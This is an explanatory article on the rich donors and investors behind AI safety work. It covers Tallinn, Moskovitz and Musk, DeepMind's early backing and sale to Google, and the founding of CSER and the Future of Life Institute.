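# Wealthy donors and investors in AI safety and the founding of AI laboratories

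## The donors, their money and the routes it takes

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, above all the loss of human control over it. A small group of rich people paid for much of the field's early growth, and some of them also own part of the companies whose work worries them. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, led the first investment round of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in 2021. He also co-founded the nonprofit that published an open letter in 2023 asking for a pause in AI development. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in the same Anthropic round. The New York Times called him the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety (excerpted in Matrice Jacobine, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, 2026).

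Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering so far. Moskovitz told the Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. The couple moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Tallinn still holds his through his investment company, Metaplanet.

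Whether money like this made AI safer or mostly gave AI companies more funding depends on what each payment bought and what would have happened without it. Judging that requires some knowledge of who paid and on what terms.

### The donors

Tallinn, born in 1972, helped to write Kazaa, a file-sharing program, and then Skype, the internet telephone service that gave him his first fortune. Accounts differ on when he sold his Skype stake. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* points to eBay's purchase of the company in 2005, while Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* dates his sale to 2009. By Semafor's count, he invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups. He also bought cryptocurrency, and told Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, that he kept most of his personal wealth in it. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*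 lists him as a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that makes grants and campaigns on AI, and as a former investor director of the London laboratory DeepMind. According to CzechCrunch, Forbes now puts his fortune at a little over $20 billion, most of it in Anthropic shares. He cannot sell them yet because of a lock-up, a period after a listing in which earlier shareholders must keep their stock.

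Moskovitz left Facebook after four years but kept his shares, and in 2011 his stake of about 6% made him the youngest billionaire on the Forbes list, according to the partisan watchdog InfluenceWatch. After leaving Facebook, he co-founded Asana, which sells project management software. Tuna quit her job as a Wall Street Journal reporter in 2011 to work full-time on giving the money away. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own and has given more than $5 billion, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Almost all its grants follow recommendations from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that global health, not AI, has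 received the largest share of the couple's money, including $308 million for the Malaria Consortium.

Elon Musk made his first large fortune from PayPal, the online payment company, and a far larger one from the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Fortune (2026) put his net worth at nearly $700 billion in January 2026. He was an early investor in DeepMind, helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit and later started his own laboratory, xAI.

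Peter Thiel's fortune also comes from PayPal, which he co-founded, and from Facebook, where he was the first outside investor. Three of these fortunes therefore came from those two companies. In the 2000s Thiel gave money to Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky was one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could kill everyone. doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Jaan Tallinn*, which is not a strong source, lists Thiel with Musk and Tallinn among DeepMind's early backers.

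Two more donors made their fortunes in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, a Canadian programmer born in Russia, published the plan for Ethereum in 2013, when he was nineteen. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, and its currency, ether, made him rich. His best-known gift to AI safety was a donation of cryptocurrency to FLI. Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. He promised to give away much of his wealth. In 2022 he led Anthropic's second investment round, worth $580 million, according to Singh's *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains*. FTX collapsed that November, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

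Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, and his fortune comes from its shares. His philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Sciences, made about $10 million of AI safety grants in 2025, compared with $409 million for Coefficient Giving, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the charitable funding platform Manifund. Schmidt is also an investor in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*.

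### Why they chose AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2020 Tallinn, drawing on the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, put the chance that humanity would not survive the century at one in six, according to Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* He had started as a sceptic. According to Semafor, he changed his mind after four hours with Yudkowsky in a restaurant at San Francisco airport in March 2009. Kahn traces the worry to Tallinn's investment in DeepMind, but DeepMind was founded in 2010, so Semafor's order of events is more likely.

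Many of these donors came to the cause through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find how money and time can do the most good. Tuna arrived at a similar method by interviewing hundreds of experts over a year. Many of them told her to fund whatever she felt passionate about. She ignored this advice because she thought that donors, who are mostly rich and healthy, would then overlook the people who most need help. She decided to ask how many people a problem affects, how many others already work on it, and whether philanthropy has a real chance of making progress.

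AI does well on the first two of these because a catastrophe could kill everyone and, around 2010, almost nobody was paying for work to prevent one. Progress is much harder to show. For global health, Coefficient Giving estimates the years of healthy life that a grant will save. According to Forbes India, it requires each dollar to do as much good as $2,000 in the hands of someone who earns $50,000 a year. There is no comparable count of AI catastrophes averted, so a donor who accepts the first two arguments still has to rely on somebody's judgement for the third.

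Tuna also has a reason for funding AI safety that does not depend on the risk of extinction. She compares AI to nuclear power, where she says early accidents led the United States to regulate the industry nearly out of existence, and the world lost a tool against climate change. Better rules at the start might have prevented both the accidents and the backlash. She says AI companies are under heavy pressure to move fast, so managing the risks requires coordination between companies and between countries, and philanthropy can fund work towards that.

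Musk came to AI safety more through a book's argument than through the effective altruism movement. Kahn names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote on the dangers of superintelligent machines, as an influence on him. The effective altruism label has also lost some of its appeal. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* says Bankman-Fried's conviction seriously damaged the movement's credibility, and Tuna told Forbes India that she prefers to stress the ideas over the name.

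### What a gift buys and what an investment buys

Tallinn has both invested in and donated to Faculty, a London firm that builds machine-learning systems. In 2020 Metaplanet held just under 9% of Faculty's shares, which entitle Tallinn to part of the price if someone buys the firm. He also gave Faculty money for AI safety research: 350 ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, then worth about $316,000. These gifts entitle him to nothing, although a shareholder who gives to his own company gets a little of the money back. If the $750,000 raised Faculty's value by the same amount, up to $67,000 of the increase belonged to Metaplanet.

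He told Kahn that he gave coins because selling them first would have meant paying tax on their rise in value, leaving less to give. The same is true of shares that have gone up a great deal, which is one reason large donors so often give assets instead of cash.

Shares in a company are its equity. Someone who owns 1% of a firm that sells for $1 billion receives about $10 million, before debts and any special rights of other investors. Equity often brings votes, but a company can separate the two. Anthropic has one class of ordinary shares with one vote each and another with none, and Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon owns 1.92 billion of the non-voting shares. Three further classes carry control but no financial value. A large stake in Anthropic is therefore poor evidence of much influence over the company.

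Early stakes also shrink as a percentage when a company sells new shares to other people, which is called dilution. If an investor owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and the company sells 100 new ones to others, the investor's stake falls from 10% to 5%. Dilution doesn't necessarily make an early backer poorer, because the new buyers may pay a much higher price per share, but it does reduce the backer's voting power. Tallinn told the Estonian business paper Äripäev that several later rounds had heavily diluted Metaplanet's holding in Anthropic (*Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini*, 2025). CzechCrunch cites a Forbes estimate that the remaining stake is 1.15%.

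An investor can negotiate for influence that does not depend on the size of their stake, such as a board seat, which comes with a vote, or a role as a board observer. Observers may attend meetings and speak, so they can argue against a risky product launch, but they cannot vote on it. Moskovitz was a board observer at Anthropic.

Donors have less formal control over their money than investors do. Once a gift is complete, the money belongs to the charity, and its directors decide how to use it. The donor can restrict the gift to a purpose, such as research on one kind of AI failure. But in the United States, state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing charitable purposes, and courts have often turned away donors who did not reserve a right to sue. In practice, a donor's strongest influence comes from deciding whether to give again. A charity that depends on one person's yearly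 gifts may well listen to that person more closely than a company listens to a shareholder with 1%.

Tuna and Moskovitz also give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities that sponsor them. A donor who puts money or shares into one takes the tax deduction at once and can recommend later which organisations should get the money. The sponsoring charity legally owns the money from the first day, but nearly always follows the donor's advice. US law sets no deadline for paying it out, whereas a private foundation such as Good Ventures must distribute roughly 5% of its assets a year.

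In an ordinary company, shareholders can sue directors who betray their interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, so a shareholder would have a weak case against directors who delayed a profitable model for three months of extra testing. The people the public purpose is supposed to protect cannot sue if the directors neglect it. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A safety donor who also holds shares therefore has a legal route to complain that the rest of the public lacks, which is a modest argument for holding them.

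Outsiders have even less control over philanthropy. Tuna told Stanford PACS that governments must justify themselves to voters and businesses answer to shareholders. She regards philanthropy's relative freedom from such constraints as an advantage because it lets a foundation take risks under uncertainty. Dagens PS reports the opposite view, a complaint that a few very rich people gain disproportionate influence over society when they alone decide which problems matter. How favourably one sees this freedom depends on how far one trusts the donor.

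The counterfactual effect of a payment is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a venture capital fund is ready to provide all of the $10 million a laboratory wants, a safety-minded investor who provides $1 million of it instead changes who owns that share of the company but not the laboratory's budget. Tallinn built his investing on this idea. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* reports that before he invested in Anthropic, he asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to look for offers from venture capital funds, so that his money would replace someone else's and not speed up AI development. The argument is sound if the rival offer was real and of similar size. It is weaker if having a well-known safety donor's name at the head of a round helps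 attract other investors or staff.

### The routes

A pledge's strength depends on its wording. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Dagens PS notes that they can withdraw the promise. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* sets out his pledge to give, each year for five years, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of one ether. In 2024 that price was $2,100, so his minimum was $42 million, and he reported $51 million in grants.

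US charities may not support candidates, so donors pay for political campaigns with their own money and get no tax deduction.

| Route | Example | What the giver holds afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority investment | Tallinn in DeepMind | A small block of shares | Semafor |
| Founding gift | Tallinn to CSER | No shares; often a lasting role | Estonian World |
| Pledge | Tallinn's five-year promise, counted in ether | The money, until he pays it out | Tallinn |
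| Lead investment | Tallinn in Anthropic's $124 million first round | Shares, and a larger say in the terms | Singh |
| Grant round | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026: $34.10 million from Tallinn, $29.03 million from Moskovitz | No shares; influence over the next round | Manifund |
| Donated shares | Tuna and Moskovitz's Anthropic stake, moved to a nonprofit | No personal profit | Forbes India |
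| Political spending | Moskovitz's donations to Democrats | No enforceable claim | Matrice Jacobine |

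## DeepMind's first backers and investing for influence

DeepMind is the oldest of today's leading AI laboratories, and the first in which people who feared advanced AI invested. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. They met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through a nonprofit he was funding that aimed to prevent a disaster from the kind of AI they wanted to build.

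### How donors became investors

The nonprofit was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and which became MIRI in 2013. The singularity in its name is the moment when machines start to improve themselves faster than people can follow. At first Yudkowsky wanted to bring that moment closer. Within a few years he concluded that a self-improving machine would probably kill everyone unless somebody worked out beforehand how to give it the right goals, and the institute took up that problem. Thiel was its best-known early donor. By MIRI's count he gave more than $1 million, a large sum for an organisation with a handful of staff.

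Thiel also supported the Singularity Summit, which the institute first held at Stanford in 2006. Most academics avoided talking about human-level AI at the time, so the summit was one of the few places where people who expected it could meet. *Book Review*, by the blogger millicosm, places DeepMind's founders in this scene, along with Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

DeepMind's founders knew about the danger. Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of Hassabis came out in 2026, traces the company to a lecture that Legg gave in 2009. Mallaby told the podcast host Tim Ferriss (2026), in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, that Legg predicted superintelligence for about 2030 and warned that people might not be able to control it. An audience member complained that Legg had described a threat to humanity without offering any way to stop it, and Legg giggled as he repeated the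 complaint. Mallaby thinks people laugh at the idea of annihilation because it is too absurd to take in.

Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 summit in San Francisco. Cade Metz wrote in the New York Times in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel at Thiel's house in the city. According to Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Hassabis had prepared for the meeting. He knew that Thiel had been a strong chess player, so he talked about why the bishop and the knight are so different when they are worth about the same, instead of pitching the company. Thiel invited Hassabis and Legg back the next day to talk about it.

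Jaan Tallinn entered the same circle as a reader. He told the physicist and podcast host Steve Hsu in April 2026 that he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype. About a thousand essays were scattered through a blog Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Tallinn wrote software that put them in order, labelled the links and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Then he sent a cold email, which led to their airport meeting in 2009.

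After that meeting he began to fund the few small groups working on the problem, including, according to Kahn, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He also started to appear at the summit. At Effective Altruism Global in 2018, the moderator Nathan Labenz recalled hearing Tallinn speak at the summit about eight years earlier, when Tallinn had just left Skype and was deciding what to do next. Tallinn also made contacts through MIRI. Semafor reports that he met Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic, that way.

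In 2010 very few rich people thought that human-level AI was possible, and the rest had no reason to fund work on building or restraining it. Anyone who wanted money for either purpose had to ask the same few people, which helps explain why a network for preventing dangerous AI produced investors in AI.

### Who put money in

Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm, made the first large investment. Mallaby puts it at $2 million and Metz at £1.4 million, or roughly $2.2 million at the time. Mallaby says the money bought half of DeepMind at a valuation of $4 million. This is right if the $4 million included the new money, but if it was the company's value before the investment, the fund got a third.

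Metz and Mallaby differ more on who was behind the investment. Metz focuses on Thiel. Mallaby says the enthusiast was Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund who had worked with Thiel at PayPal and had pushed the fund into SpaceX. Thiel was interested but kept his distance. He and the other partners disliked that the company was in London, and Nosek won them over by promising to fly there for board meetings. It helped that Founders Fund didn't decide by vote. Thiel believed that voting selects startups nobody objects to, while a venture fund earns its profits from a few that look absurd, so he let a partner with enough conviction go ahead.

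Mallaby's account has a bias to allow for. He spent more than thirty hours talking with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, and Hassabis saw Nosek more than any other investor. But Mallaby also interviewed Thiel, who has no obvious reason to play down his own part in such a successful investment.

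Tallinn also invested early and joined the board. He told Hsu that he has known Hassabis since about 2011, so he probably invested after Founders Fund did.

Elon Musk invested later. He met Hassabis at the SpaceX factory near Los Angeles, where, according to the private bank LGT, each man argued that his own project was the most important in the world. Walter Isaacson, in his 2023 biography of Musk, dates the meeting to 2012 and says that Musk then invested $5 million. Kahn traces Musk's fear of AI to this investment. The dates fit that explanation for Musk but not for Tallinn.

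The other large backer was Horizons Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests the money of the businessman Li Ka-shing. It had no known connection to the people around MIRI and seems to have invested for financial return. The technology site Recode reported that DeepMind had raised more than $50 million by January 2014. Founders Fund's first investment was therefore about 4% of the total, and Musk's was at most 10%.

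### What a small stake buys

An investor with a few per cent of a company cannot tell it what to do, but Tallinn and Musk could hope to get information, access to the people in charge and a voice in their decisions.

Information was the easiest thing for investors to get. Research laboratories publish some of their results, but usually late, and they rarely publish their plans. A director sees budgets, hiring and the research programme months before outsiders do. An ordinary shareholder has a right to much less, although founders tend to answer a well-known backer's questions. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI rather than to earn a return.

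A safety-minded director is also constrained by British law, which requires directors to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders, and by a duty of confidentiality to the company. If Tallinn had seen something alarming at a board meeting, he could have argued about it there, but he could not simply have told the newspapers. He could have resigned, but he would then have lost access to the information that board members received.

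Founders Fund began with far more formal power than DeepMind's other backers. Changing a British company's constitution takes 75% of the votes, so a shareholder with more than a quarter can block it. But Founders Fund was the backer least interested in using its power for safety. Thiel did not want to direct the company. He thought that sitting on boards was mostly a waste of a partner's time, and that startups should succeed or fail on their own.

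Investors have the most influence over a company when it needs more money, and DeepMind's investors put commercial pressure on it. As the funding rounds grew, other partners at Founders Fund began to ask what the product would be. Hassabis found the question maddening, because he thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, would transform every product. Nosek kept promising that the fund would lead the next round, but in the third round it backed out of leading at the last minute, though it still put in some money.

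This probably made a sale more attractive. DeepMind had no product and rising costs, and its most enthusiastic backer could not secure his own firm's support. A large technology company could pay for computers and salaries for years without DeepMind having to raise another funding round.

A takeover ends all three kinds of influence together. The buyer pays the shareholders, appoints its own directors and no longer needs the old ones. Small investors usually cannot prevent this, because venture contracts commonly include drag-along clauses, which let a majority of shareholders force the rest to sell on the same terms. An investor who buys a stake for influence may therefore lose that influence just when the company becomes valuable enough for a much larger company to want it.

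### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Recode reported a price of $400 million, while British newspapers reported £400 million, then about $650 million. Mallaby also gives $650 million, so the lower figure may come from confusing pounds with dollars.

Musk tried to stop the sale to Google. Isaacson writes that Musk and Nosek tried to raise enough money to buy DeepMind themselves, and that Musk called Hassabis on Skype from a closet at a Los Angeles party and spent an hour telling him that Larry Page of Google should not control the future of AI. Hassabis sold to Google anyway. Musk's investment had bought him access to Hassabis and a chance to be heard, but he could not match Google's offer. Mallaby estimates that Google put nearly $10 billion into DeepMind's research over the next ten years.

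The sale came with safety conditions. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that Google had agreed not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Google also agreed to set up an ethics board. In 2019 Hal Hodson reported in the Economist's magazine *1843* that a contract signed before the sale, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, gave this board, rather than Google's management, control of any AGI that DeepMind might create.

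These accounts credit the founders with the terms. Unlike the investors, the founders could refuse a deal. Facebook had also held talks about buying DeepMind, and any buyer would have got little for its money without the founders and their researchers. Tallinn may well have encouraged them as a board member, and they had spent years among people who talked about these risks. But that sort of influence comes from friendship and argument, and he could have had much of it without owning shares.

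### The ethics board and the talks on autonomy

Google never published a list of the ethics board's members. Accounts of its work describe a single meeting, held at SpaceX in August 2015 and attended by Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Musk therefore still had access to DeepMind more than a year after he stopped being a shareholder.

It didn't help DeepMind. A few months later Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mallaby's book on Hassabis's side of the story, which was that he had invited both men in good faith and they had used what they heard of DeepMind's plans to "double-cross him". Musk's reasons were at least partly about Page, who controlled the leading laboratory and had called it "speciesist" to worry about machines replacing humanity. To someone who did worry about that, a rival laboratory could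 look like a safety measure.

Hassabis had counted on having no serious rival. The reviewer compares his hope to the Manhattan Project, with the best researchers on one team. Tallinn described the same plan to Hsu in more practical terms. DeepMind would build a comfortable lead, then stop near the dangerous point and use the time to make the technology safe. The time for safety work would last only as long as the lead, whether that was two years or two months. Tallinn says the plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Researchers and ideas move between the laboratories, so none stays far ahead.

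The ethics board's meeting at SpaceX may have helped to start OpenAI, even though the board was supposed to restrain a company that already existed. I would not attribute OpenAI's founding to that meeting alone, because Musk already distrusted Google. But information about a laboratory's progress is useful to anyone who wants to compete with it, and the investors who sought it for the sake of safety could not ensure that it served only that purpose.

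DeepMind's founders meanwhile tried to regain some independence. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. One idea was a company limited by guarantee, a British structure without shareholders that many charities use. The founders argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google refused, and that spring DeepMind's managers told staff that the talks were over. A review council made up mostly of Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

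The founders had little to bargain with by then. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of £477 million for 2019, and its parent company wrote off a £1.1 billion debt that year. The early investors had no formal part in these talks because Google had bought their shares seven years earlier.

The military condition has also weakened. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the post announcing the change. That pledge covered all of Google and was separate from the promise made at the sale, but the older promise seems unlikely to constrain Google much when Hassabis defends the new policy.

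### What Tallinn and Musk took from it

In November 2014 Musk wrote, in a comment on the website Edge that he soon deleted, that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had any idea how fast the field was moving. He expected something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. Five years was too early, but he was right that progress was faster than most outsiders believed. His investment had worked as a way of buying information, and he concluded from what he learned that Google needed a competitor.

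Tallinn now claims only modest influence. He told Hsu that he tries to catalyse good things, but doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. He still respects Hassabis, but supposes that much of Hassabis's effort goes into Google's internal politics. By 2023 he was calling his whole strategy of investing for safety a failure.

He is also unsure whether some of the work he funded did good or harm. He says it is much easier to be confident of having an effect than of having a positive one, and a good deal of technical safety research has turned out to make AI more capable. The same doubt applies to his shares in DeepMind.

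### Whether the money sped up AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously. Altman was teasing an opponent, but the connection he described is real. Thiel's gifts helped sustain the institute, DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the institute's summit, and his fund's $2 million got the company started. Later funding rounds supported DeepMind until its sale to Google, which then put in billions. Google's lead gave Musk a reason to back OpenAI.

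The record of 2010 suggests that DeepMind would have struggled to find the money elsewhere if Founders Fund had refused. Before Founders Fund, the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw a religious side to AGI and spoke of finding God's algorithm. Most other people thought the plan was crazy. The usual counterargument is that DeepMind would have found the money anyway, because Hassabis would not have given up after one refusal. He had wanted to build AGI since he was about seventeen, and Mallaby says he would happily have done it at a university if that had been possible.

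The reply is much stronger from the end of 2012. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. In December they auctioned their tiny company. Metz reports that Baidu, Microsoft, Google and DeepMind all bid, and that Google won with a bid of $44 million. DeepMind's investors had no part in the breakthrough, and after it any team as good as Hassabis's could have found a backer. So the early money probably brought DeepMind forward by two or three years, and the field by less.

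Tallinn's idea was to displace money from investors who don't care about safety. In 2010 there was almost no such money to displace, so Founders Fund's first investment added to what DeepMind could do. Tallinn and Musk invested later, alongside a venture firm that would probably have bought more shares if they had not. Their investments are easier to defend because DeepMind could more easily have replaced the money, but for the same reason they could gain little by threatening to withhold it.

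## How private gifts founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute

Between 2012 and 2014, Tallinn also helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Boston, two institutes that would study dangerous technology from outside the companies building it. Neither cost him much at the start. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* puts his initial spending on CSER at close to $200,000, about a tenth of what Founders Fund first invested in DeepMind.

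A gift of that size can't pay a research team for long, but it can pay someone to organise talks and write grant applications, while a university or a board of famous scientists gives the project credibility. A public launch or a conference then shows larger donors that serious people have taken up the subject. Few of those donors would have given first, because a foundation that backs an unknown group on a strange topic can't cite earlier backers to defend its decision if the group wastes the money. CSER waited almost three years for the grant that paid for its first large research project, and FLI waited ten months.

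### How CSER began

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen. Price (2013), in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, recalls that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price was about to take up a professorship at Cambridge, where he already knew Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society who had long warned about technological risks, especially from biotechnology. Price decided to bring Rees and Tallinn together.

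He did not share Tallinn's pessimism, and wrote in 2013 that he had yet to see a strong case for it. But he saw no good reason to be confident that people would be safe if machines overtook them. Tallinn compared work on the problem to wearing a seat belt, which makes sense even if an accident is unlikely and the belt occasionally makes an injury worse.

The three men announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a 2013 post by the centre's acting manager, Tallinn's money paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and the staff time needed to apply for grants. It also bought part of the manager's time from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which could then hire part-time staff to cover those hours.

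Cambridge provided most of CSER's non-financial support. Its humanities research centre, CRASSH, hosted CSER and handled the logistics, and its Centre for Science and Policy offered contacts in government. Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church and the philosopher David Chalmers joined the advisory board. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* describes CSER's goal as directing to the problem a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and "of the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence".

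### From seed money to an endowed chair

The founders looked for public money first. In January 2013 they and the Future of Humanity Institute asked the European Research Council to fund a five-year project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". Price and Rees led the bid with the economist Partha Dasgupta and with Nick Bostrom of Oxford. The bid passed the first two rounds, and CSER reports that the assessors ranked it highly but rejected it in the final round.

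Two more private donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, then added to Tallinn's funding. Wage worked in finance and gave to the causes his research suggested were most important. Elenowitz ran an angel fund, which invests in young companies, in New York. Their gifts paid for another year of workshops, publicity and fundraising, so much of the donors' money in CSER's first years went toward finding other donors.

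The search succeeded in 2015. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded a project on extreme technological risk under Price from October 2015 to September 2018, according to its *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, and later backed a successor project. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to its *About us* page, and the full-time team later grew to fourteen. CSER also helped set up a sister centre at Cambridge, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the Leverhulme Trust funded with £10 million.

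In 2019 the Isaac Newton Trust, which Trinity College had set up to support research at Cambridge, made a five-year grant to CSER, and private donors matched it. CSER's *Fundraising Success* describes a shift from a "start-up" research group to an established one. It thanks supporters including the Grantham Foundation, which works on the environment, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes Tallinn's money. By June 2022 SFF had given CSER more than $200,000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, so Tallinn's later support through the fund was roughly equal to his first contribution.

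FLI has since also become a donor to CSER, helped by a huge cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. The Future of Life Institute's grant record *University of Cambridge* lists $1 million for CSER and states that FLI's support paid for a five-year director's post. The historian Matthew Connelly took up the post in July 2023 and has since left. Before leaving, he discussed with a donor, Carl Feinberg, how best to support the centre, and Feinberg endowed a professorship there with several million dollars. A university invests an endowment and spends only part of the return each year, so the professorship does not end when a grant does. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Rees calls the gift a step towards making CSER permanent.

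In 2026 CSER is one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023. Its position is more secure than in 2012, but it still depends on gifts. CSER's *Support us* says that none of its work would be possible without donors.

### What a donor cannot decide at Cambridge

CSER's researchers work for the university. A board of electors, which includes academics from elsewhere, chooses Cambridge's professors, and the academic who leads a project is responsible for how it spends its grant. According to CSER, Tallinn's formal position is a seat on the advisory board. Another Cambridge centre, the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, gave its main donors a smaller role. The centre's *Funding* states that David and Claudia Harding, whose foundation paid its core costs, had no seat on the management board and did not control its projects.

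CSER's research suggests that these limits are real, since only part of it concerned AI, Tallinn's main worry. Dasgupta, who chaired the centre, helped to organise a Vatican workshop on the environment in 2014. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* says the workshop's report partly informed Pope Francis's encyclical on climate change a year later. Connelly, whom CSER could not have recruited without FLI's money, was writing a book about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and apocalyptic movements.

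CSER also worked on AI. In 2018 it and the Future of Humanity Institute published a report on how criminals and hostile states might misuse AI, which recommended more care about publishing some results. Cambridge credits the report with influencing OpenAI, which held back some of its results in early 2019. Cambridge made this claim in its submission to the 2021 national research assessment, which helps decide how much public money each university gets, so the university had a strong reason to make the influence sound large.

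University rules can prevent a donor from choosing a professor, but a researcher on a two-year contract still knows who might fund the next contract.

### FLI and the Puerto Rico conference

Tallinn founded FLI in March 2014 with the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. It had no university backing, and its board ran it unpaid. A donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation held the grant money, so a group made up almost entirely of volunteers could give away millions without building its own payments office.

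The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) names its early supporters. Tallinn alone paid for the first conference. Wage, who had also given to CSER, helped pay other costs, as did Nisan Stiennon, Jacob Trefethen and the writer Sam Harris.

The conference took place over three days in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Its 79 participants discussed what advanced AI might do and how to keep it safe. The meeting led to a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Its wording was mild enough for people in the industry to sign, including DeepMind's founders and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. More than 8,600 people had signed by the end of the year.

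Elon Musk attended the conference, and on 15 January he announced a gift of $10 million for research. He already feared AI, but the conference gave him a list of respected researchers who agreed that the subject was worth studying. He cited their agreement as his reason for giving. Musk was also an adviser to CSER (CSER, 2015), but FLI ran the programme.

### The grant competition

FLI opened a worldwide competition for about $6 million of Musk's gift. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015), about 300 applicants asked for around $100 million, and the organisers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals by 17 May. Sixteen reviewers took part, and on 1 July FLI announced 37 awards, about one for every eight applicants. FLI gives the total as $7.1 million, but the awards it lists add up to about $6.7 million. Bostrom's joint centre with Cambridge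 received $1.5 million, and the other 36 awards averaged about $145,000.

| Lead researcher | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A strategic research centre for AI | $1,500,000 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | AI that learns human values | $342,727 |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests | $250,000 |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | AI that explains its decisions | $200,000 |
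| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control over autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | AI that acts as a human supervisor would have | $50,000 |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts, a project on AI's future | $49,310 |

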